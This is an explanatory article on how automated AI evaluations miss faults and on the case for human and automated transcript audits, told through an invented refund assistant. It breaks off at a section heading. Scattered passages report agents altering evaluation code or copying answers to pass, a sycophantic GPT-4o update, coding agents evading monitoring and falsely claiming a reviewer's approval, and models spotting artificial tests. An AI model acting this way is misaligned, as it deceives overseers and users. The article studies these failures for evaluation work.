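# Human audits as a check on automated AI evaluations

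## Automated evaluations and the ways a failure gets past them

Companies that build AI systems rely heavily on automated evaluations, in which software gives the system a prepared task, records what it does and marks the result, with no real user involved. These tests are quick, and developers can repeat them after every change. But the results vary from run to run and the marking contains mistakes, so some faults pass the tests and reach the public. One remedy is a human audit, where people read a planned sample of what the system did, or of the marks it received, to check whether the automated results are right. Opinions differ on how much these audits add and on whether staff, users or outsiders can best find what the tests missed.

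### From task to score

Most of the vocabulary comes from software engineering. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains it. A *task* is a single test with a defined input and criteria for success, and a *trial* is one attempt at a task. The *transcript* is the complete record of a trial, including the system's replies, calls to outside tools and intermediate steps. A *grader* marks the trial as pass or fail. An *evaluation suite* is a fixed collection of tasks that the developer runs together, and the headline score is usually the share that the system passes.

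The examples from here on use an invented customer-service assistant that answers a shop's customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. It sometimes gives the wrong deadline for claiming a refund. In one task in its suite, a made-up customer who bought a kettle three weeks ago might ask how long she has to return it. The assistant looks up the order and replies, and the grader compares the reply with the shop's policy.

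That grader can be a program, a language model or a person. A program is fast and cheap, and works well where someone can define success exactly, but it is brittle. Anthropic's guide reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, in part because the grading program rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score was 95% after engineers fixed the grading and task faults and gave the model less restrictive surrounding software. A *model judge*, which is a language model with written marking instructions, handles free text and paraphrase better, but its marks can vary. Developers have to check them against human marks on a *calibration sample*, a set of cases that both people and the judge have marked. People are the standard for the other two kinds of grader, but they are slow and expensive, so they mark few cases.

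A program that inspects the shop's database would pass any trial in which the refund was processed correctly, even if the refund assistant had told the customer the wrong date. That error is in the assistant's message, so this example assumes that the suite uses a model judge.

### Where chance enters

If the developer runs the whole suite twice without changing anything, the two scores will probably differ. One reason is how a language model generates text, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and typically draws one token at random according to them. A different token early in a reply can change everything after it. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a support agent given the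 same customer message may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third.

On long tasks these differences compound. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs, so any one of them would have shown the tester the problem.

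Developers can turn off the random draw by setting the temperature, which controls how widely the draw ranges over the possible tokens, to zero. The software then always takes the token with the highest score. Even so, identical requests often give different replies. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers. Servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect that order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a graphics processor repeats the same multiplication a thousand times with exactly equal results. The load on the server, and with it the batch size, is what changes from one request to the next, according to a passage from that article that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. Numerical precision and hardware matter too, as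 *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) documents by comparing accuracy across 12 configurations with the random draw switched off.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three coding models ten times each, in several set-ups, on the 500 software-repair tasks of a benchmark called SWE-Bench-Verified. Within a single set-up, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The computers on which an agent works also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the same model gained 6 percentage points on the same tasks when engineers lifted strict limits on memory and processing power. The engineers also had the impression that pass rates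 fluctuate with the time of day, though they had not measured this.

The choice of tasks also adds chance to the score, even if every system gives the same reply every time. Two hundred tasks are a small sample of what customers might ask, and a different two hundred would give a different score. If a system would pass 90% of all possible tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2 percentage points. Some tasks are also wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, such as official answers that contradicted the policy the agent had to follow.

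The model acting as judge can also give different verdicts on the same material. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent identical material ten times to each of four model judges, with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the least stable judge gave conflicting verdicts in about 5% of the comparisons between runs, and the most stable in 0.13%. For his main judge, this noise largely averaged out over a whole benchmark, and the limited number of prompts added more uncertainty to the ranking of models. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two older, small OpenAI models at their default temperature and found that on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. These rates come from judges that had to pick the better of two answers, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. Checking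 whether a stated deadline matches the policy is probably easier, so neither figure applies directly to the refund assistant.

Developers have two standard measures of how consistently a system succeeds. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the system succeeds at a task with probability p and the trials are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested succeeded in 34.4% of trials on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

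If the agent had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 under 1%. The real values are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. So luck accounts for only part of what a single run gets wrong. Pass^k is the more relevant measure for a customer-service assistant, because a customer who is given a wrong date is not helped by the assistant getting it right in other conversations. Anthropic advises using pass^k for products whose users expect reliable behaviour every time.

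### Three ways past the test

**No task provokes the failure.** Suppose the assistant gets the deadline wrong only for gifts, and no task in the suite involves a gift. The assistant can then get a perfect score every time the suite runs. The tasks cover only what the developers thought of and what they have added from complaints, but customers ask about other things too.

**A task provokes the failure only sometimes.** The suite contains the right question, but the assistant happens to answer it correctly during the test.

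**The failure appears and the grader passes it.** How often this happens depends on the grader's *catch rate*, the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Its *false-pass rate* is the share of real failures that it passes. A grader can have a high *true-pass rate*, the share of correct results that it passes, and still have a low catch rate. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), model judges assessed feedback on high-school students' faulty programs. Their true-pass rate was above 96%, but their catch rate was below 25%.

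The effect on the headline score follows from the two error rates that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines. If a is the true share of correct results, the expected measured pass rate is

a × (true-pass rate) + (1 − a) × (false-pass rate).

A lenient grader raises the score through the second term, and a grader that rejects correct answers lowers it through the first. The two errors can cancel, leaving the score about right even though the individual marks are unreliable.

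*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) is a company's study of its own product, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, human readers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated gate, the pass-or-fail check that could block a release, had caught two. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, which included the first, the readers confirmed 23 distinct defects, none of which the gate had flagged.

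That zero is the catch rate of the gate, which failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A model judge scored the same conversations for quality, but the gate did not use those scores, so the zero does not measure what the judge caught. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which described trouble with the shopping cart or order confirmation. Its marking instructions had no heading for such faults, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The release process had no way to use these notes, and people found the defects by reading the transcripts.

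How a developer should respond to a miss depends on whether it would happen again. A *random miss* is a failure that the evaluation missed by chance and might catch on another run, such as one that a task provokes only sometimes. A *systematic miss* is a failure that the evaluation would miss however often it ran, such as one that no task provokes. Grader errors can be of either kind. A judge may pass a wrong date on one run and fail it on the next, but if its instructions contain last year's deadline, it will pass that wrong date every time.

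An automated judge can therefore be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the small open model LLaMA-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3% when it scored the same answers three times. On mathematics, the correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.026, close to no relation.

### The refund assistant in numbers

The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a week, of which 5,000 concern refunds. It misstates the refund deadline in 10% of those, which is 500 conversations a week, or 0.5% of the total. The suite has 200 tasks, five of them about refunds, and the developer runs each task once. The model judge catches 60% of failures, a generous assumption given the lower figures in *Beyond Consensus*.

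Assume that every refund task leads the assistant to state a deadline, that it errs as often in the test as with real customers, and that the trials and the judge's mistakes are independent of one another. On any one refund task, the suite catches the fault only if the assistant makes the error and the judge marks it:

0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

The suite misses the fault on that task with probability 0.94. The chance that it misses on all five is

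0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73.

A developer who runs the suite once therefore has a 73% chance of seeing no sign of a fault that reaches 500 people a week. Most of that chance comes from runs in which the assistant gives the right deadline in all five trials. These have a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, and even a perfect grader would find no error in them. The other 14 percentage points come from runs in which the assistant errs at least once and the judge passes every error.

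Even in the remaining 27% of cases, the developer may miss the fault. Usually only one task out of 200 will fail, which lowers the headline score by half a point. Scores in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues moved by several times that amount with no change to the system. Someone who watches only the score will therefore notice nothing unusual, even though the wrong date is obvious in the failed transcript. A fault like this, which raises no error and does not visibly move the headline scores, is a *quiet failure*. A customer may discover the mistake only when the shop turns down a late claim.

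The 73% also rests on the assumption that every miss is random. If the judge's instructions contain the wrong deadline, the judge will miss this fault on every run.

### What people can add

Human safeguards take three forms. In a human audit, staff read a sample of transcripts or grades at regular intervals. *User reports* include complaints, bug reports and ratings from people who used the system or were affected by it. In an *external audit*, people who do not work for the developer examine the system, with some agreed access and some right to report what they find.

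There are four views on which safeguard to rely on most. The first is that people must regularly read what the system did, because nothing else reveals what the graders miss. The second is that automated tools should do most of the reviewing while people check those tools. The third is that users and affected outsiders will notice faults before anyone in the company does, and the fourth is that a company's checks on itself need outside auditors. The disagreement is largely about whether repeating an automated test catches the failures it missed before, how many cases people would have to read, and how reliably they would judge them.

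## The view that people must regularly read what the system did

An automated suite will miss the refund assistant's error about gifts if nobody at the shop thought to test for it. Someone who knows the policy can still notice the wrong date when reading a customer's conversation about a gift. This is the main argument for having people read transcripts regularly. A more accurate grader does not weaken this argument, because the extra accuracy helps only with the checks the grader already makes.

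In Anthropic's guide, the engineers say they do not take scores from their own tests at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts behind them. The guide advises teams to read a sample every week. It also warns that reading takes time, coverage is uneven, and tired reviewers judge less well. It treats reading as one of several layers of protection, with automated tests as the first line of defence before a release.

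Kirgis and colleagues argue more broadly for log analysis, the systematic study of everything an agent received, did and produced. A good score justifies releasing an agent only if it reflects what the agent can do, if that ability carries over to real use, and if the agent does nothing dangerous along the way. A pass or fail result alone can't confirm any of these. Kirgis and colleagues let language models do much of the reading but want people to read examples first, refine the criteria and check the models' labels.

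### From free notes to automated tests

hamel.dev's *AI Evals* sets out a full procedure for such a review. The guide answers questions that Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar received while teaching a course on evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. They call the procedure error analysis.

The team first draws roughly 100 transcripts covering different kinds of users and requests. Some transcripts in every batch should be chosen at random. If the team picks only conversations with complaints or other warning signs, it may never see a kind of failure that produces no such sign.

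Someone who knows the product and its users then reads the transcripts and writes a free-form note on whatever went wrong from the user's point of view. For the refund assistant, the notes might say "gave the ordinary deadline for a gift", "asked for the order number twice" or "said the parcel had shipped but gave no tracking link". The language model may not have caused the missing link, since the shop may never have connected the assistant to its tracking system. The reader records it anyway and looks for causes later. In a long transcript she can stop at the first failure, because later ones often follow from it. hamel.dev advises her to read at least 30 transcripts before asking a language model for suggestions, because early suggestions can bias her judgement.

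Next she groups similar notes into types of failure and counts them. All the wrong dates might go into one group at first, until she notices that most of them concern gifts. She keeps reading until new transcripts stop adding types or changing the existing ones.

The counts help the team decide what to fix first. Many faults need only a repair, such as adding the gift rule to the assistant's instructions. The team builds automated checks only for failures that persist after the obvious repair, because a model judge needs human-marked examples and regular maintenance. If the assistant still gets gifts wrong, the developer could add several gift purchases to the suite, with a check that the date in each reply matches the policy. Software can then test for this fault after every change.

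Husain and Shankar typically see teams repeat the full review every two to four weeks, and they recommend reading 10 to 20 transcripts a week in between. A new review is needed straight away after a major product change or a surge in complaints.

The guide warns against writing detailed marking criteria before anyone has read a transcript, because reviewers who are busy checking items on a list can overlook problems that are not on it. In its example, a support agent hands refund requests to a human, as the company's policy requires. Someone marking the agent against that policy would pass every conversation, and the team realises how frustrating customers find the handoff only after reading several of them.

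Husain and Shankar present all this as opinion drawn from practice, and they sell training in the methods they recommend. They report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects, but they do not compare their results with those of teams that worked differently. The number of errors a reader finds also depends heavily on which transcripts are chosen. A sample of 100 refund conversations from the refund assistant would contain about ten wrong deadlines, while 100 drawn from all its conversations would contain 0.5 on average.

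### Failures that the tests passed

Some of the best measurements of what graders miss come from software development. Each of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real problem in an open-source project. The benchmark counts a model's fix as correct if it passes a set of prepared tests. In the project, a maintainer would read the fix and decide whether to merge it into the code.

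*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and were not told whether a person or a model had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, for example, its adjusted score was 50%.

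Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked, but the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. Both kinds of rejection support the case for human readers, but only the first shows that the tests passed broken code. When METR also counted fixes that a maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

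The comparison disadvantages the models in one respect, because they had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the remaining problems. The newest model it examined dates from late 2025.

An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), reached a more striking result on much less evidence. The model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its fixes and found none ready to merge. However, only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the other 11 provide no evidence about false passes. One of those four lacked working core functionality, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per fix to make these four acceptable.

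A transcript can also show that an agent reached the right answer in a way that makes the pass meaningless. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases of web-browsing agents copying benchmark answers they found online, and of agents altering the evaluation code to report success. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped a harder benchmark called SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

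Models can also remember answers from their training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the software's later release notes. A person reading that reasoning could see that the model had relied on memory rather than skill, which the grader could not detect.

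### Correct work that the tests failed

Reviews also find mistakes that make scores too low. In the CORE-Bench case, where Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%, an Anthropic researcher found overly strict number matching, ambiguous tasks, and tasks with a random element that nobody could reproduce exactly. Kirgis and colleagues put the underestimate from the strict matching at 17%. Much of the rise must therefore have come from the other corrections and from the less restrictive software around the model, which is not part of the grading.

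The faulty airline benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, is closer to the refund assistant. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which the more capable agents did worse. Two model judges examined failed transcripts, and one flagged 35 tasks as possibly faulty while the other flagged 33. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand and judged 25 of the 50 faulty, including nine with policy conflicts. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and the two lists shared 20.

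When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise is automatic, since removing tasks that agents tend to fail raises the average. But they had good reason to remove any task whose official answer breaks the policy, because it cannot test whether an agent follows the policy.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the problem description had not mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed.

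About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed even if the other 362 are sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%. In 2024, three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the benchmark's 500, but they missed flaws that became easier to find once a strong model had repeatedly failed the same problems.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

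This audit found that some tests were too strict and some descriptions too vague, so correct work failed. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers named this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. That difference favours human readers, at least for faults that let incomplete work pass. But the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither count includes what the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one person's audit of the whole set found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

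In a test of dangerous abilities, a wrongly low score can hide a risk because it makes the model look safer than it is. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity exercises, with ten attempts at each. Its staff read a selection of transcripts of failed attempts from ten of the exercises and noticed that some models were refusing to take part. They then used programs to search all 6,390 transcripts.

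UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. One model did not engage with the exercise in at least 30% of its attempts. It called the tool for submitting answers about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often to submit an apology. UK AISI therefore could not tell whether the model was able to solve the exercises it had not tried. People reading the transcripts noticed this pattern, and software measured it. UK AISI acknowledges that its reading followed no strict protocol and that a better approach would include a proper sampling procedure.

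Reviewers' findings depend heavily on whether they start with failed or passed attempts. UK AISI and the audits of τ-Bench Airline and SWE-bench Verified started with failures, so they were likely to find mainly correct or unattempted work that had been marked as failed. METR started with passes and found work that should not have passed. The greatest risk for the refund assistant's developer is wrong dates that the judge accepted, so its staff need to read conversations that passed.

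### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Finding a fault does not help if nobody with the power to delay the release acts on it. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

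The update's automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".

Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. The company gave more weight to its good quantitative results than to the testers' vague unease.

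By Sunday something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the decision to launch a mistake.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to get favourable ones.

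The episode supports human review, but less strongly than it may first appear. The testers were talking to the model themselves, not reading a planned sample of transcripts. They sensed a problem that no evaluation measured, but they did not identify it. OpenAI also does not report how often testers say such things about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they feel that most updates are slightly off, the remark was weak evidence at the time, even if it looks prescient now. The testers might have identified the problem as sycophancy if they had saved the conversations that bothered them and grouped their notes.

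The clearer lesson is about authority, because the testers could give an opinion but their doubts did not stop the launch. The model judge's notes on the coffee-ordering agent similarly went unused.

OpenAI announced that it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on people's impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also said that it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and publish the known limitations of even small updates. It made these promises on 2 May 2025, a week after the release, so its account cannot show whether they worked.

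If reviewers can hold a release, false alarms will delay harmless updates. The refund assistant's developer could limit these delays with a narrow rule. For instance, one confirmed wrong deadline would hold the release only until someone had found out how common the error was.

### Better tests, good outcomes and selected successes

Kirgis and colleagues reject the objection that developers should simply write better tests instead of reading regularly, arguing that designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find or every way a task can go wrong. The history of SWE-bench supports them. Experts vetted the first set, but both it and its recommended replacement turned out to be badly flawed. Still, each fault that readers find can become a test, so a stable product should need less reading over time. hamel.dev accepts this and suggests that a mature system may need only a monthly review.

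Another objection is that only an agent's results matter, not how it reached them. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that copied its answer from the internet may fail when there is no answer to copy. The objection has little force for the refund assistant anyway, because the harm lies in what it tells the customer, which is in the transcript.

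Kirgis and colleagues also claim that reading a few transcripts closely yields more information than running more trials. They do not measure this, and whether it is true probably depends on the fault. More trials could expose an error that the assistant makes only occasionally, if the grader recognises it.

The strongest objection is that these cases are a biased sample, because people write about reviews that found something and rarely about those that found nothing. The GPT-4o episode is famous because the update went wrong in public, and OpenAI chose its 138 problems because a model kept failing them.

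METR's 2026 study is less open to this criticism. Maintainers reviewed every test-passing fix that the five models produced on 95 tasks, and METR would have had a result to report whatever the maintainers decided. The tasks came from projects whose maintainers had agreed to take part, but the models' pass rates on them were close to those on the full benchmark.

METR also published a check in which maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid fix in only one task. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited from the same benchmark. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed and asked whether the tests and descriptions were fair, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular fixes deserved to pass. Applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark would greatly overstate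 how often it rejects good work.

Good evidence shows that people find faults that automated graders miss, and in METR's study they found many. But that study was a single review of computer code by experts, so it does not show how often a monthly reading of customer-service conversations would reveal something new. The shop could find out for its own assistant by recording how many hours each review took and what, if anything, the reviewers found.

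## The view that automated review should do most of the work

The case for automation starts with how long reading takes. At two minutes each, reading the refund assistant's 100,000 weekly conversations would take about 3,300 hours, or a full week's work for 83 people. The shop's staff can therefore read only a sample, while a model can read every conversation and apply the same written instructions to each.

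Human reviewers are also inconsistent. In METR's study, maintainers rejected fixes that their own projects had already merged. On this view, people should set the standard, grade enough cases to check a model judge against it, and then review its work occasionally. Even Anthropic's guide, which recommends weekly reading, says occasional human review is enough once the grading system is robust.

Companies that use or sell automated review tools make the same case. Arize (2026), which sells monitoring software for AI products, asks how anyone could find the patterns in 50,000 transcripts a week by reading them. It compares three tools launched this year, including its own, that read the transcripts automatically. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes model judges as faster and cheaper than human annotation for qualities such as relevance and tone. Spotify uses the judges to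 better choose which ideas to test, but still runs the tests on real users.

The refund assistant shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a model judge reads all 5,000 refund conversations in a week, catches 60% of the wrong deadlines, as before, and passes 98% of the correct ones. It flags 300 of the 500 wrong deadlines and 90 correct replies, so staff have 390 conversations to check. If staff instead read 100 conversations at random, they would find about ten wrong deadlines.

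That comparison assumes the judge can recognise the fault. If the judge doesn't have the separate rule for gifts, it may read every conversation about a gift and flag none of them.

### Searching transcripts with a model

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, explain how to search a large collection of transcripts. The group includes staff from UK AISI, METR and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They call any automated method for finding a pattern in transcripts a *scanner*, whether it is a simple word search or a model with written instructions. Their examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source library for building scanners and running them over many transcripts. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is another tool for this kind of work.

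The analyst starts with a question, such as whether a test score can be trusted. She gathers the transcripts into a database and removes incomplete runs and personal information. She then reads some of them herself, a step that Dubois and colleagues say people are often tempted to skip. They suggest including passes, failures, tasks whose results varied between trials, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. After reading, she chooses a specific sign that would help answer her question, builds a scanner to look for it, and checks the scanner's findings before relying on its counts.

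In their worked example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity exercises. The researchers read some low-scoring transcripts and saw the agent refuse key steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. To see how common this was, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few cases, but when they checked the results by hand, they saw that models also used other words to refuse, so they needed a more sophisticated scanner.

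For the refund assistant, a word search could find every reply that mentions a refund. A model could also check whether each of those replies states a deadline, and whether the deadline is right for that kind of purchase.

A scanner can also look for faults that no one has named in advance. Dubois and colleagues suggest first asking the model to identify any errors, or giving it an "other" category and asking it to explain what it puts there. An "other" category might have helped the company with the coffee-ordering agent, whose judge put its notes about the shopping cart under "brand voice". Dubois and colleagues report that model-based scanners look promising for some signals, such as explicit signs of cheating, but that their performance varies with the setting. They recommend combining these scanners with human oversight.

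Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* found that a model agreed most with people when it commented freely on each step of a transcript, rather than on the whole transcript at once. Atla sells tools for this work, but it too maintains that people must look at transcripts.

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that the agency has used model-assisted tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations. Large collections of transcripts are especially useful for finding rare behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and of misrepresenting success in a similar share. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Someone who read 100 sessions would expect to see about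 two cases of each, and could easily see none.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can test questions they didn't think of by building tests from real use. They take a recorded conversation, remove names and other identifying details, and cut it off just before one of the system's replies. The new version of the system writes that reply, and a grader marks it. If one in 50 refund questions concerns a gift, the shop has 100 such conversations to use every week.

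Eve's *The eval harness behind our voice agent* describes a system of this kind for telephone calls. Seventeen automated scorers, some models and some simple rules, grade every call when it ends. Each confirmed failure becomes a permanent test that later versions must pass. When a bug sent some callers to the wrong number, Eve says it captured every instance, tested its fix on those calls before release, and cut misdirected transfers by two-thirds.

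HOAi's *How we evaluate AI agents* reports a suite of more than 1,000 automatically generated scenarios. Its 174 test cases for processing invoices each refer to a real run and record details such as the payment type and the number of items. These details let engineers see, for example, that the agent fails specifically on invoices with several items and an unmatched vendor. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither account includes an outside check.

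Real conversations make the questions more realistic, but a person or a program still has to mark the replies. If nobody notices a wrong refund date, it is never confirmed as a failure and so never becomes a test. Eve's claim to have captured every misdirected call can only cover the calls its checks could recognise. A wrong number is easy to recognise once someone knows to look for it, but a wrong date that looks plausible is harder to catch.

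Replaying also works best for a single reply. If the new version asks a question that the old one did not, the customer's recorded next message no longer fits. The developer must then either stop the replay or have a model play the customer.

### Models that probe other models

An automated auditing agent is a model that looks for bad behaviour in another model by talking to it. A person describes what to look for, such as deception or help with a crime. The auditing agent invents a situation, plays the user, and may make up results for the other model's tool calls. It can change its approach after each reply. A judge then scores the transcripts, and people can read the most worrying ones first.

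The shop could set such an agent to look for misleading refund advice. The agent might ask about a refund for a gift, then for a gift without a receipt, then for a gift that arrived late. A fixed test suite cannot follow up on an odd answer. But the agent still needs a way to identify wrong answers, which for the refund assistant means having the correct policy for gifts.

These audits also have a weakness, because the model being tested may notice that the situation is artificial and behave better than usual. Small mistakes can reveal the test. Dubois and colleagues recall that error messages in AgentHarm, an evaluation of harmful behaviour by agents, contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it, and that people discovered this only later.

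Researchers have tried counting how often a model's output mentions that it suspects a test, but this misses unstated suspicions. They have also asked models whether a transcript looks realistic, without knowing how accurate the answers are. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a different method, in which a judge receives one transcript from an audit of a coding agent and one from real use, and has to pick the real one. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time.

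The researchers found this measure smoother and more reliable than counting expressed suspicions. But it depends on another model's judgement, and the model under audit might detect something the judge does not.

### Automated audits of the tests

Automation can also check the tests themselves, which the audits of SWE-bench and τ-Bench Airline left largely to people. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool for checking tests in which an agent carries out a task on a computer. BenchGuard gives a model the task instructions, the reference solution, the program that marks the answer, and the settings of the computer environment. The model then looks for contradictions among them.

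The automated review has six stages. It first identifies what output the task asks for, then checks the reference solution, the marking program, the instructions and the environment in turn. Finally, it merges findings that a single repair would fix, so that one mistake does not appear several times. Each finding comes with evidence and a confidence score, and an expert decides whether it is right. An audit of 50 complex biology tasks with five different models cost less than $15, or under 30 cents a task.

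Those 50 tasks came from a benchmark called BIXBench. Experts had already re-reviewed them and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. Together, the five models exactly matched 20 of the 24 (83.3%). A model judged the matches, but the researchers checked by hand every match included in that figure. The revised set comes from Phylo, a company where several of the researchers work, though they say the experts made their revisions independently of the tool.

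The figure is the share of expert-found faults that the tool also caught. It does not measure false alarms, because nobody had established whether the tool's additional findings were real defects. Without knowing how many were false alarms, a developer can't tell how much expert time the automated audit would take.

BenchGuard also found faults that experts had missed. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, had been through several rounds of review by its creators and nine subject experts. BenchGuard still found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions asked for drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the marking program checked for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

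Tu and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders become attached to their own solution and assume its hidden choices are obvious. A model comparing the four parts starts without that familiarity.

BenchGuard does not cover open-ended conversation, so the shop could not run it on the refund assistant. But the shop could borrow the idea and have a model compare the current refund policy with the tasks and the judge's instructions. This would be a good way to find last year's deadline in those instructions, though it would not help if the written policy was wrong.

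### What agreement with people measures

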